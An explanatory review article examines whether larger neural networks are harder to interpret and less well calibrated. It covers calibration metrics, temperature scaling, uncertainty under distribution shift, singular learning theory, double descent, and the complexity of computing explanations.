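# Does making neural networks larger make them harder to understand and their confidence less trustworthy?

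## The claim and the measures used to test it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. In each training step, the network makes a prediction on an example, a formula measures the error, and an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. After millions of steps, the network can classify images, translate sentences or write text. The usual measure of a network's size is its number of parameters. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) ran eleven language models, ranging from half a billion to 14 billion parameters, on one laptop. Commercial models are usually far larger, though their makers seldom publish their parameter counts.

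Critics of deep learning, the branch of AI that uses networks with many layers, have long said that as networks gain parameters, they become opaque, fail in ways nobody foresees, and report confidence that does not match how often they are right, especially on data unlike their training data. This criticism concerns size, meaning the parameter count alone. Size needs to be distinguished from scale, the joint growth of parameters, training data and computing power, because developers usually increase all three together. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence on confidence in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that deeper and wider image classifiers were more overconfident, but wrote that they could not "claim causality".

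### The claim as its holders put it

An ambitious version of the criticism comes from Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*. All twenty authors list the company VERSES as an affiliation, and their white paper promotes an alternative to current methods: active inference, a theory that treats an intelligent system as one that gathers evidence for its own model of the world. Such a system minimises a quantity called variational free energy:

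$$\text{free energy} = \text{complexity} - \text{accuracy}$$

Accuracy here is how well the model predicts its observations. Complexity is how far the data have pushed the model's beliefs from where they started. The system pays for extra accuracy in complexity, so it should drop useless detail, and Friston and colleagues expect the compressed descriptions that remain to be easier for people to interpret. Methods that pursue accuracy alone pay no such price. (This complexity is not a parameter count. A network's effective complexity, meaning how flexible it really is after training, can be far below what its parameter count suggests.)

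The white paper treats confidence as a separate complaint, though retellings often combine the two. In active inference, every belief carries a measure of its own precision. Friston and colleagues argue that AI systems not designed to act to reduce uncertainty "will struggle to assign confidence to their predictions", and that users cannot tell how sure these systems are, which makes them "black boxes". This meaning of "black box" is narrower than the usual one because it concerns hidden confidence, not hidden reasoning. The paper mentions size only in passing, when its introduction objects to progress "by merely adding more data, parameters, or layers". Its argument is theoretical and does not rely on measurements of small and large networks.

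Developers usually train classifiers on the negative log likelihood rather than on accuracy alone. This penalty grows as the probability given to the right answer shrinks. Averaged over all possible examples, it is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true ones, so ordinary training rewards accurate probabilities to some degree. But a network learns from only a finite sample of those examples, so training does not guarantee that its probabilities will be accurate.

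Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, link the problem more directly to size. They argue that reliable estimates of a model's uncertainty matter more than ever "in a world of massively overparameterized models", and that Bayesian methods can supply them by keeping a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single setting. Their example is a question about whether the chemical code OS(=O)(=O)O stands for osmium tetroxide. It stands for sulfuric acid, but Bing Chat, running GPT-4, answered yes with 100% confidence, and Llama-2-70B answered yes with 90%. This is weak evidence about size because it includes neither a smaller model nor a Bayesian one. Papamarkou and colleagues also concede that the computing power Bayesian methods require is the main obstacle, and that if estimating uncertainty makes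 predictions worse, that power might be better used on the predictions.

In *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, Melev and Kauermann (2025) point out that Bayesian updating can be rewritten as an optimisation problem. They therefore question whether the resulting spread of parameters should be called uncertainty.

More recent statements of the claim vary considerably in strength. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, a doctoral thesis that takes a Bayesian position, accepts that larger models and datasets reduce the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and claims only that they leave its structural cause in place. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in their title, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, but write in the abstract that such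 models "may have become less reliable". Chakrabarti (2026) opens *Reliability Scales Inversely* with the unhedged statement "Bigger language models are less reliable."

The answer then depends largely on what "reliable" means. Chakrabarti measures how much the rate of unsupported claims rises between the start and end of a long answer, relative to its starting level. On one benchmark, the rate rose by 14% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 153% for one with 32 billion. But the small model started at 63% and the large one at 11%. These figures imply final rates of about 72% and 28%. The larger model's error rate grows faster but stays far lower throughout, which is not what most readers would understand by "less reliable".

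### Two rival views

Many researchers believe the opposite, that larger models are more reliable and their confidence more trustworthy. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which larger models' confidence matched their accuracy better, though its own tests, which varied the wording of questions, found only a mild and inconsistent gain. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), similarly reports that models judge their own answers better as they grow, but that their confidence is worse on complex or unfamiliar tasks.

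The other rival view is that size is mostly beside the point and that training decides. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual tests reward guessing. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point; a model that answers "I don't know" has none. Santosh Vempala, one of the researchers behind the argument, proposed a repair in a talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*: one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know", and a deduction for a wrong answer. With a deduction of $k$ points, answering at a probability $p$ of being right earns on average

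$$p - k(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when $p > k/(1+k)$. A deduction of 9 points makes it worth answering only above 90% confidence. Under the common scheme $k$ is zero, and guessing always pays.

As evidence, OpenAI compares two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Their accuracy is nearly equal, but the older model's error rate is almost three times as high. OpenAI adds that deciding when to decline may be easier for a small model. A model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to work out which of its answers to trust. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) supports the same view with a training method, CaOPD, that made an 8-billion-parameter model's confidence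 match its accuracy about as closely as it does in frontier systems.

### Three claims in one

The criticism combines three claims that need different tests. The first claim is that larger networks are less transparent, meaning that people have more trouble finding out correctly why a network gave a particular output. A plausible explanation may be false, so a test has to check it, for instance by altering the part of the network it names and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The second claim is that larger networks fail less predictably. To test this, people or a second program try to predict which inputs a network will get wrong. The third claim is that larger networks have less trustworthy confidence, especially on unfamiliar data, and testing it requires statistics.

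The three don't always occur together. A weather service might use a program nobody understands to issue rain probabilities that perfectly match how often it rained. A short list of hand-written rules is fully transparent, but it may assign badly wrong confidence levels to its conclusions.

### From raw scores to confidence

Faced with $K$ possible answers, a network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each, called a logit. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

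$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the option with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.67. The formula has no option for "none of these", so, as Miani notes, a network that learned to sort cats from dogs will still return a value for a picture of a pizza.

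Language models apply the same function to pick the next piece of text, so researchers can read a model's confidence from the probability it gives its answer. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which is often the only option with commercial systems. The two measures can disagree. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used stated percentages and cautions that they may partly reflect how a model follows instructions or how the prompt frames the request.

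### Calibration, the Brier score and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its record: of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Formally, for every confidence level $p$,

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

No finite test can check this at every level, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

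$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf is their average confidence. The best possible score is zero. The score depends on the number of bins, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, while Shen and ffrench-Constant and colleagues used 10.

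The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A model that is right with probability $q$ gets its best expected score by reporting exactly $q$, so statisticians call this a proper scoring rule.

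Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every answer, and Model B assigns 0.7 to every answer. Model C assigns 0.9 to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 0.4 to the other 40, of which 16 are right.

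| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 70% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

All three models have the same accuracy. ECE reveals A's overconfidence but is the same for B and C, even though B's confidences are useless for deciding which answers to check. With C, a user can accept the 60 confident answers, expect six errors among them, and send the remaining 40 to a person. AUROC is higher for C but the same for A and B, because it depends only on the order of the confidences, not their values.

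The Brier score separates all three models, but it mixes several things in one number. At 70% accuracy, a model that can't tell which questions it is more likely to get right can score at best 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is B's score. A's score is 0.04 higher, the square of its 0.2 overconfidence, and C's is 0.06 lower because it can tell the questions apart. The base figure changes with accuracy, so comparisons between models can mislead. Someone who guesses blindly among four options with a confidence of 0.25 scores 0.1875 on average, better than Model B, which is right nearly three times as often.

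In support of the rival view that larger is better, ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished questions to 15 frontier models and found that the larger model in each generation had the lower (better) Brier score. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and the smaller Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The larger models were generally more accurate as well, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gap comes from better calibration.

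ECE has a similar weakness, because it can improve when accuracy rises toward a level of confidence that barely changes. In Shen's tests on grade-school science questions, ECE fell from 0.497 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.023 for the largest. Accuracy rose from 34% to 92%, while the median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on every task. Discrimination improved much less, from an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.66, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with 89% accuracy had an AUROC of only 0.51. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) similarly found that accuracy rose with size across five model configurations while the ranking quality of their confidence stayed level.

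### Temperature scaling

Overconfidence of Model A's kind has a cheap remedy. Temperature scaling divides all of a trained network's raw scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give a top probability of about 0.51 instead of 0.67. A temperature below 1 makes the model more confident. Engineers choose $T$ using labelled examples that the network did not train on. The highest score stays the highest at any temperature, so the answers and the accuracy do not change.

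When only a single confidence $c$ is available, such as a stated percentage, the corresponding formula converts it to log-odds, divides by $T$ and converts back. A temperature of about 2.6 turns each of Model A's 0.9s into 0.7, and A becomes B. No temperature turns A into C. Shen proves the general point: any correction that keeps confidences in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged, along with every achievable trade-off between the share of questions a model answers and its error rate on them. (With a full softmax over many answers the order of questions can shift somewhat, because the losing scores matter too.)

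The single-number version also cannot move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other. The smallest Qwen2.5 model stated high confidence but was right on only 22.4% of questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Temperature scaling therefore could not bring its ECE below 0.5 − 0.224 = 0.276, and Shen measured 0.283.

### Unfamiliar data and two kinds of uncertainty

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later, such as new hospitals, new slang or a camera in fog. In symbols, $P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{new}}(x, y)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the right answer. Calibration always depends on both the model and the data, so a correction that works on one body of data may fail on the next. In Shen's study, the best temperature for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was 0.97 on the science questions,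 close enough to 1 to suggest that the model needed no correction, but 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

The reason for a model's uncertainty also begins to matter under shift. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of asking a model whether a coin the user just flipped landed heads or tails. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. For example, a model trained on little text about Mongolian tax law has high epistemic uncertainty about that subject. A softmax probability of 0.5 could reflect either kind of uncertainty.

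The Bayesian way to separate them is to consult many plausible versions of the network. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, write the prediction as an average over $S$ parameter settings $\theta^{(s)}$ that all fit the training data $D$ reasonably well:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p\bigl(y \mid x, \theta^{(s)}\bigr)$$

An ensemble, several networks that developers train separately and then average, is a common stand-in. Suppose the average for "heads" is 0.5. If every network gives 0.5, they agree that the matter is a toss-up, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half give 1 and half give 0, each is sure and they contradict one another, which points to epistemic uncertainty. Entropy $H$, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, puts numbers on this:

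$$H(\text{average prediction}) = \text{average of the } H\text{s} + \text{disagreement}$$

The total is 1 bit in both cases, but it comes entirely from the average of the individual entropies in the first and entirely from disagreement among the networks in the second. This split is only as reliable as the collection of networks, because networks with the same weakness will agree on wrong answers.

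The distinction matters in practice. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* trained small add-on classifiers, called probes, to estimate a model's uncertainty from its internal activity. Probes trained on artificially induced ignorance beat the baseline in 11 of 12 settings, but those trained on ambiguous questions, an aleatoric signal, beat it in only 8, and their discrimination often got worse.

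### What a fair test holds fixed

To isolate the effect of size, an experimenter has to vary the parameter count while keeping data, accuracy, architecture and post-training constant.

Training data is the first thing to control when comparing models of different sizes, because it determines which questions are unfamiliar. If the larger of two models was trained on ten times as much text, a question unlike anything in the smaller model's training data may resemble many examples in the larger model's. A test on "shifted" data then measures the difference in training data rather than the difference in size. Both models should be trained on the same examples and tested on the same questions.

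The models' accuracy has to match because, as the Qwen2.5 figures show, a change in accuracy can lower ECE even when confidence stays the same. Where accuracy cannot be matched, applying temperature scaling to every model before comparing them partly addresses the problem. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends this because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration between models.

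Models from different developers tend to differ in architecture (how a network's parts connect) and in much else, so a difference in their results may not be due to size. Comparing a smaller and a larger model from the same family reduces this problem, and can make the effect of size look less dramatic. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) made 15 such comparisons on questions about medical images. The larger model was better calibrated in 8 and worse calibrated in 7.

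Post-training is the later training that turns a plain text predictor, or base model, into an assistant or a reasoning model. It can change how readily a model guesses or declines to answer. OpenAI's two models had very different error rates despite almost the same accuracy, so comparing a small model with a large one reveals little about the effect of size if their post-training differed.

Few experiments do all four. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* held accuracy fixed by keeping only the 1,436 questions that its three models all got right or all got wrong. On those questions, the Brier score got worse as model size increased from 8 to 12 to 14 billion parameters, as the critics would predict. But the models were a Llama, a Gemma and a Phi, from different developers, and the filter probably favours very easy and very hard questions.

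Matching models on accuracy also limits what we can learn from a test. The matched comparison can help determine whether the extra parameters themselves make a model harder to understand or its confidence less trustworthy. But a hospital choosing between a small model and a large one gets the large one's accuracy along with its parameters, so the unmatched comparison is the relevant one for that decision.

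## What theory says about parameter count, confidence and explanation

Changing a network's parameter count and nothing else is hard in an experiment but easy in a mathematical model, where the mathematician decides what the data look like and how training behaves. However, each theorem holds only under its assumptions, and some of these are very different from how developers build and train networks.

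### Parameter count and effective complexity

In classical statistics, every parameter has a price. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for choosing between models, sets the total price at

$$\frac{k}{2}\ln n$$

for a model with $k$ parameters and $n$ training examples. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A statistician subtracts this penalty from the model's log likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data, and prefers the model with the highest result.

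For a network with one million parameters and 50,000 training images in ten classes, the penalty is 500,000 × ln 50,000, or about 5.4 million nats. Guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, per image, and about 115,000 nats for the whole training set. A network that gave every correct class a probability of 1 would have zero loss, so no model can improve on guessing by more than 115,000 nats. The penalty is 47 times as large. By this formula, uniform guessing on these images scores better than any network with more than about 21,000 parameters, however well the network fits. Yet networks with millions of parameters, trained on datasets of this size, classify new images well.

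The formula fails here because large neural networks usually meet neither of the two conditions its derivation relies on. Statisticians derive the penalty by asking what share of all possible parameter settings fits the data about as well as the best setting does. In a well-behaved model, $n$ examples determine each parameter to within roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with $k$ parameters the share is about $n^{-k/2}$. The penalty is the negative logarithm of this share. The derivation needs far more examples than parameters, and the fit must get worse in every direction as the parameters move away from their best values. Many large networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and otherwise output zero. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's behaviour, so the fit stays the same in that direction. Other units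 may do nothing on the training data, and their weights can then take almost any value without affecting the fit.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models of this kind, replaces $k/2$ with a number called the learning coefficient, $\lambda$. A Bayesian score for the model, in which lower is better, is then approximately

$$nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $L$ is the average loss per example at the best setting. The coefficient describes how fast the set of good settings shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. The share of settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, leaving out a logarithmic factor. In the well-behaved models for which BIC works, $\lambda$ equals $k/2$. In neural networks it can be much smaller.

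A tiny network shows why. Suppose it has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, computes $b\tanh(ax)$, and should always output zero. It does so whenever $a = 0$ or $b = 0$, so the perfect settings form a cross and not a single point. Near the centre of the cross the loss behaves like $a^2b^2$, and $\lambda$ is 1/2, where BIC would have 1. The network has two parameters but pays for only one. In the image example, the penalty drops below 115,000 nats once $\lambda$ is under about 10,600, compared with the 500,000 that BIC assumes. (The formula strictly holds only as the amount of data goes to infinity, so this is an illustration and not an estimate for any real network.)

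Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, disputes that any of this explains why networks generalise. A small learning coefficient means that many parameter settings give nearly the same function, but that function need not be simple or resemble anything in the world. Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that fits polynomials up to the fourth degree. The constant term is a single parameter, while the coefficient of $x^4$ is a product of five. Given only the data point (1, 1), most people would guess the constant function 1, but Skalse argues that the learning coefficient favours $x^4$.

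Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, was unsure about an earlier version of this example but agreed that such models exist. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with excess parameters can generalise at all, given what BIC implies, though it still has gaps, such as its reliance on unlimited data. He concedes that it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do well on real problems. Skalse accepted this as a fair statement of the criticism. Skalse's own explanation is that random parameter settings are exponentially more likely to produce simple functions than complicated ones, and that training resembles picking at random among the settings that fit the training data.

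Both sides agree that one cannot infer a network's effective complexity from its parameter count. It is less clear how effective complexity changes as networks grow. Murfet mentions Aoyagi's result that in deep linear networks, whose layers only take weighted sums, the learning coefficient stays below a fixed bound however many layers one adds. But these networks can compute only linear functions, so this is a very special case.

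### Double descent

Adding parameters to a model that already has enough to fit all its training data, noise included, often improves its performance on new data, contrary to another prediction of the classical picture. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, studied a case simple enough to solve exactly. Their inputs are random vectors with $d$ entries, and a noisy logistic rule assigns each input to one of two classes. A first layer with fixed, random weights turns each input into $p$ features. Training sets only the $p$ weights of the last layer, so the researchers can add parameters without changing the data.

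When training puts almost no penalty on large weights (almost no regularisation), error on new data peaks near the interpolation threshold, the point at which the model first has enough parameters to classify every training example correctly. At the threshold, very few settings of the weights achieve this, and noise badly distorts them. Larger models have many such settings, and training with a vanishing penalty produces the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. Error then falls again, so researchers call the pattern double descent.

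The pattern also appears in many polynomial regressions, as a commenter on Skalse's post pointed out. The peak can be avoided, since it disappeared from the error curve in Clarté and colleagues' model once they tuned the regularisation for accuracy. Double descent bears on the critics' claim because it means adding parameters can hurt or help on the same data, depending on which side of the threshold the model is on.

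### Why minimising loss favours calibration

Squared error, which the Brier score averages, and negative log likelihood are both proper scoring rules. For squared error, a little algebra shows why such a rule rewards calibration. Take all the cases to which a network gives probability $v$, and suppose the event happens in a share $q$ of them. The average squared error is

$$q(1-v)^2 + (1-q)v^2 = (v-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

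Only the first term on the right depends on $v$, and it is zero when $v = q$. A network that outputs 0.8 where the true rate is 0.7 could cut its squared error on those cases by 0.01 by outputting 0.7 instead.

This argument doesn't require the network to be a good predictor. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower its expected loss. They also prove a version for imperfect calibration. Let the post-processing gap be the amount by which a smooth adjustment of the outputs could lower the expected squared error. Then

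$$(\text{smooth calibration error})^2 \le \text{post-processing gap},$$

where smooth calibration error is a relative of ECE that needs no bins. If no such adjustment can save more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. A bound in the other direction shows that a nearly calibrated predictor has little to gain from adjustment.

If anything, theory suggests that larger networks should be better calibrated. A few extra layers can compute a smooth adjustment to a network's predicted probabilities, so a large network trained until no easy gains remain has probably made any such adjustment that would help. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a plausible mechanism, not a theorem. A model with too few parameters may be unable to make the adjustment. Their example is logistic regression with one input, $x$. Half the cases are negative, with $x$ spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are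 positive, with $x$ spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of a positive is 0 when $x$ is below −1, 1/2 when it is between −1 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. Logistic regression fits a single S-shaped curve, which cannot follow the flat stretch in the middle. Even with unlimited data, the curve with the lowest loss is severely miscalibrated.

A network can also be calibrated on average but overconfident about older patients and underconfident about younger ones. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within every sufficiently large group that a network with $k$ units could pick out. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that minimising squared error achieves this for most network sizes. For all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$, every network with $n$ units whose expected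 loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible for its size is multicalibrated to within $\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$.

The proof starts with a network of $n$ units that is miscalibrated on some group. A network with $k$ units can detect that group, and adding it to the original as a correction lowers the loss. A slightly larger network therefore does better, but this alone doesn't show that the original was poor for its size. The lowest achievable loss starts no higher than 1 and never rises as networks grow, so it can drop by a substantial amount, $\alpha$, only a limited number of times. At every other size, the best slightly larger network has almost no advantage over the best network of the original size, so the miscalibrated network must have had a higher loss than its size allowed.

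The guarantee is limited. With a tolerance of 0.01 and groups that a 100-unit network can identify, it can fail at up to 1.02 million network sizes. That tolerance also permits larger gaps in smaller groups, such as an average gap of 10 percentage points in a group that makes up a tenth of all cases. More importantly, the theorem assumes that training minimises the loss over the whole population and nearly reaches the best possible network. It does not cover gradient descent on a finite dataset, and Błasiok and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that optimisation alone ensures fairness.

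### What finite data changes

A network's loss on its training sample can keep falling while its loss on new cases rises. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower its training loss further by enlarging its scores. Suppose a two-class network has a gap of 2 between the winning and losing scores on every example, which gives a confidence of 0.88. Doubling all the scores raises the confidence to 0.98 and cuts the training loss from 0.127 to 0.018 nats per example. If the network is right on 90% of new examples, the same change raises its average loss on new examples from 0.33 to 0.42 nats.

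Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were overconfident, while many newer networks are well calibrated even though they are often larger. The 2017 classifiers had learned small datasets perfectly. Developers trained the newer networks on huge datasets, where lowering the training loss is almost the same as lowering the loss on new data. This explanation came after the findings it accounts for, so it still needs to be tested independently. If it is right, calibration depends on how flexible a network is relative to its training data.

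Excess parameters make this kind of overconfidence possible, but a model can be overconfident without them. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, generated two-class data from a logistic model and fitted a model of the same form, with $d$ parameters, to $n$ examples, where $n$ was much larger than $d$. The fitted model was overconfident at every confidence level above 50%, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$.

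The cause is ordinary estimation error. The fitted weights $\hat w$ are slightly too large, and they point in a slightly different direction from the true weights $w_\star$. When the fitted model reports a probability $p$, the true rate is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert w_\star\rVert\cos\theta}{\lVert\hat w\rVert}\,\sigma^{-1}(p) + \lVert w_\star\rVert\sin\theta\; Z\right)\right],$$

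where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, $\theta$ is the angle between the two sets of weights, and $Z$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The fraction is below 1, so it shrinks the reported log-odds towards zero. The noise pulls the average further towards 50%, because the logistic curve flattens near the top and an upward error adds less than an equal downward error removes. If the fraction is 0.9 and the noise term has a standard deviation of 0.5, a reported 90% corresponds to a true rate of about 87%.

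In simulations with 100 parameters and between 400 and 10,000 examples, Bai and colleagues found overconfidence in every case, and the most with the fewest examples. A logistic model they fitted to 25,000 real photographs in five classes was also overconfident. Their theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, no regularisation, and a parameter count that grows in proportion to the number of examples. If the parameter count stays fixed while the data grow, classical theory predicts overconfidence and underconfidence about equally often. Even within their framework, a fitted model with an unusually shaped output curve was slightly underconfident at confidence levels between 50% and 51%.

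This result only partly supports critics of large networks. The overconfidence grows with $d$, but in this model $d$ is both the number of parameters and the number of inputs, so we can't tell from the theorem which of the two is responsible. The random-features model from the discussion of double descent lets us separate the two, because $p$ varies there while $d$ stays fixed.

Clarté and colleagues examined the predictions their model made with 75% confidence, using twice as many examples as input dimensions. With almost no regularisation, the model was overconfident at every size. Adding parameters made its calibration worse up to the interpolation threshold, where only half of these predictions were right, and improved it after that.

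Tuning the regularisation for accuracy removed the peak in the error curve but not the peak in miscalibration. Tuning it for the loss made confidence much better calibrated, though it shifted from slightly too high to slightly too low as $p$ grew. Temperature scaling removed the miscalibration peak and left a calibration gap of only about 0.1 percentage points. These results come from a network whose first layer isn't trained, and from artificial data so noisy that even someone who knew the true rule would be wrong a third of the time. They show that more parameters can improve calibration, but not that this happens in networks where every layer is trained.

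### Confidence far from the training data

All of these calibration results concern new data of the same kind as the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) examines inputs that are nothing like the training data. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. An input that moves away from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, each class's score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit, and the softmax turns it into a confidence that approaches 100%.

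Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 0.1 for every unit of distance. After 10 units the gap is 1 and the confidence is 73%. After 100 units the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, since a temperature of 2 only doubles the distance needed to reach the same confidence.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical rates of change in the region. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded, or to text made from a finite vocabulary. It depends on the network's architecture but not on its parameter count, so it covers a ReLU network with 20 parameters as well as one with 20 billion. Hein and colleagues prove that in radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near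 particular training points, confidence instead falls towards an even split between the classes as the input moves away.

An experiment on artificial data shows the same split between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, built a two-class problem with two input features, for which they knew the true probabilities, and tried six methods on it. Four used neural networks, and two of these were ensembles. All six methods gave well-calibrated probabilities on familiar data, but none of the four neural methods gave uncertainties that consistently rose on unfamiliar inputs. (Extra width does not remove the differences between ensemble members either: Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, found that even in infinitely wide networks, the relative spread in test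 loss between random starting points levelled off as training data grew.)

Grefsrud and colleagues explain with a simple estimator why good calibration and caution can pull apart. After $S$ successes in $N$ trials, a Bayesian might estimate the chance of success as

$$\frac{S+c}{N+2c},$$

where $c$ sets how strongly the estimate leans towards 50%. After one success in one trial, a $c$ near zero gives an estimate near 100%, while $c = 1$ gives 67%. With thousands of trials the choice hardly matters. A bias towards 50% therefore costs little where data are plentiful and prevents extreme claims where they are scarce. It is still only a cautious default, and no method can guarantee calibration under an arbitrary shift, because the right answers in unseen regions could be anything.

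### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Theorists have studied transparency by asking how much computation a correct explanation requires. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees, perceptrons (single-layer networks that add up weighted features and apply a threshold) and multilayer ReLU networks. The models take yes-or-no features and return a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan. In the table, "fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

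| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most $k$ features reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these features settle it, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Do some $k$ features settle it? | NP-complete | Fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many inputs with these features get a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

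The labels other than "fast" name classes of problems for which nobody has an algorithm that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose "yes" answers are easy to check, and coNP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose "no" answers are easy to check. $\Sigma_2^p$ is thought to be harder still, and #P is the class for counting problems. To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose a loan model uses 60 yes-or-no features and someone claims that five of them were enough to determine a refusal. Checking this by brute force means trying all $2^{55}$ combinations of the others, which takes more than a year at a billion per second.

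The table supports the common belief that neural networks are harder to explain than simpler models, although decision trees and perceptrons are each hard to explain on one question too. It reveals little about the effect of size, because the hardness for multilayer networks already appears with a few layers. To compare shallow and deep networks, Barceló and colleagues used a finer classification of hard problems. They showed that the question about changing $k$ features is harder to answer for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. That result depends on an unproven but standard kind of assumption about the finer classes, covers only networks whose weights have limited precision, and concerns depth rather than the number of parameters.

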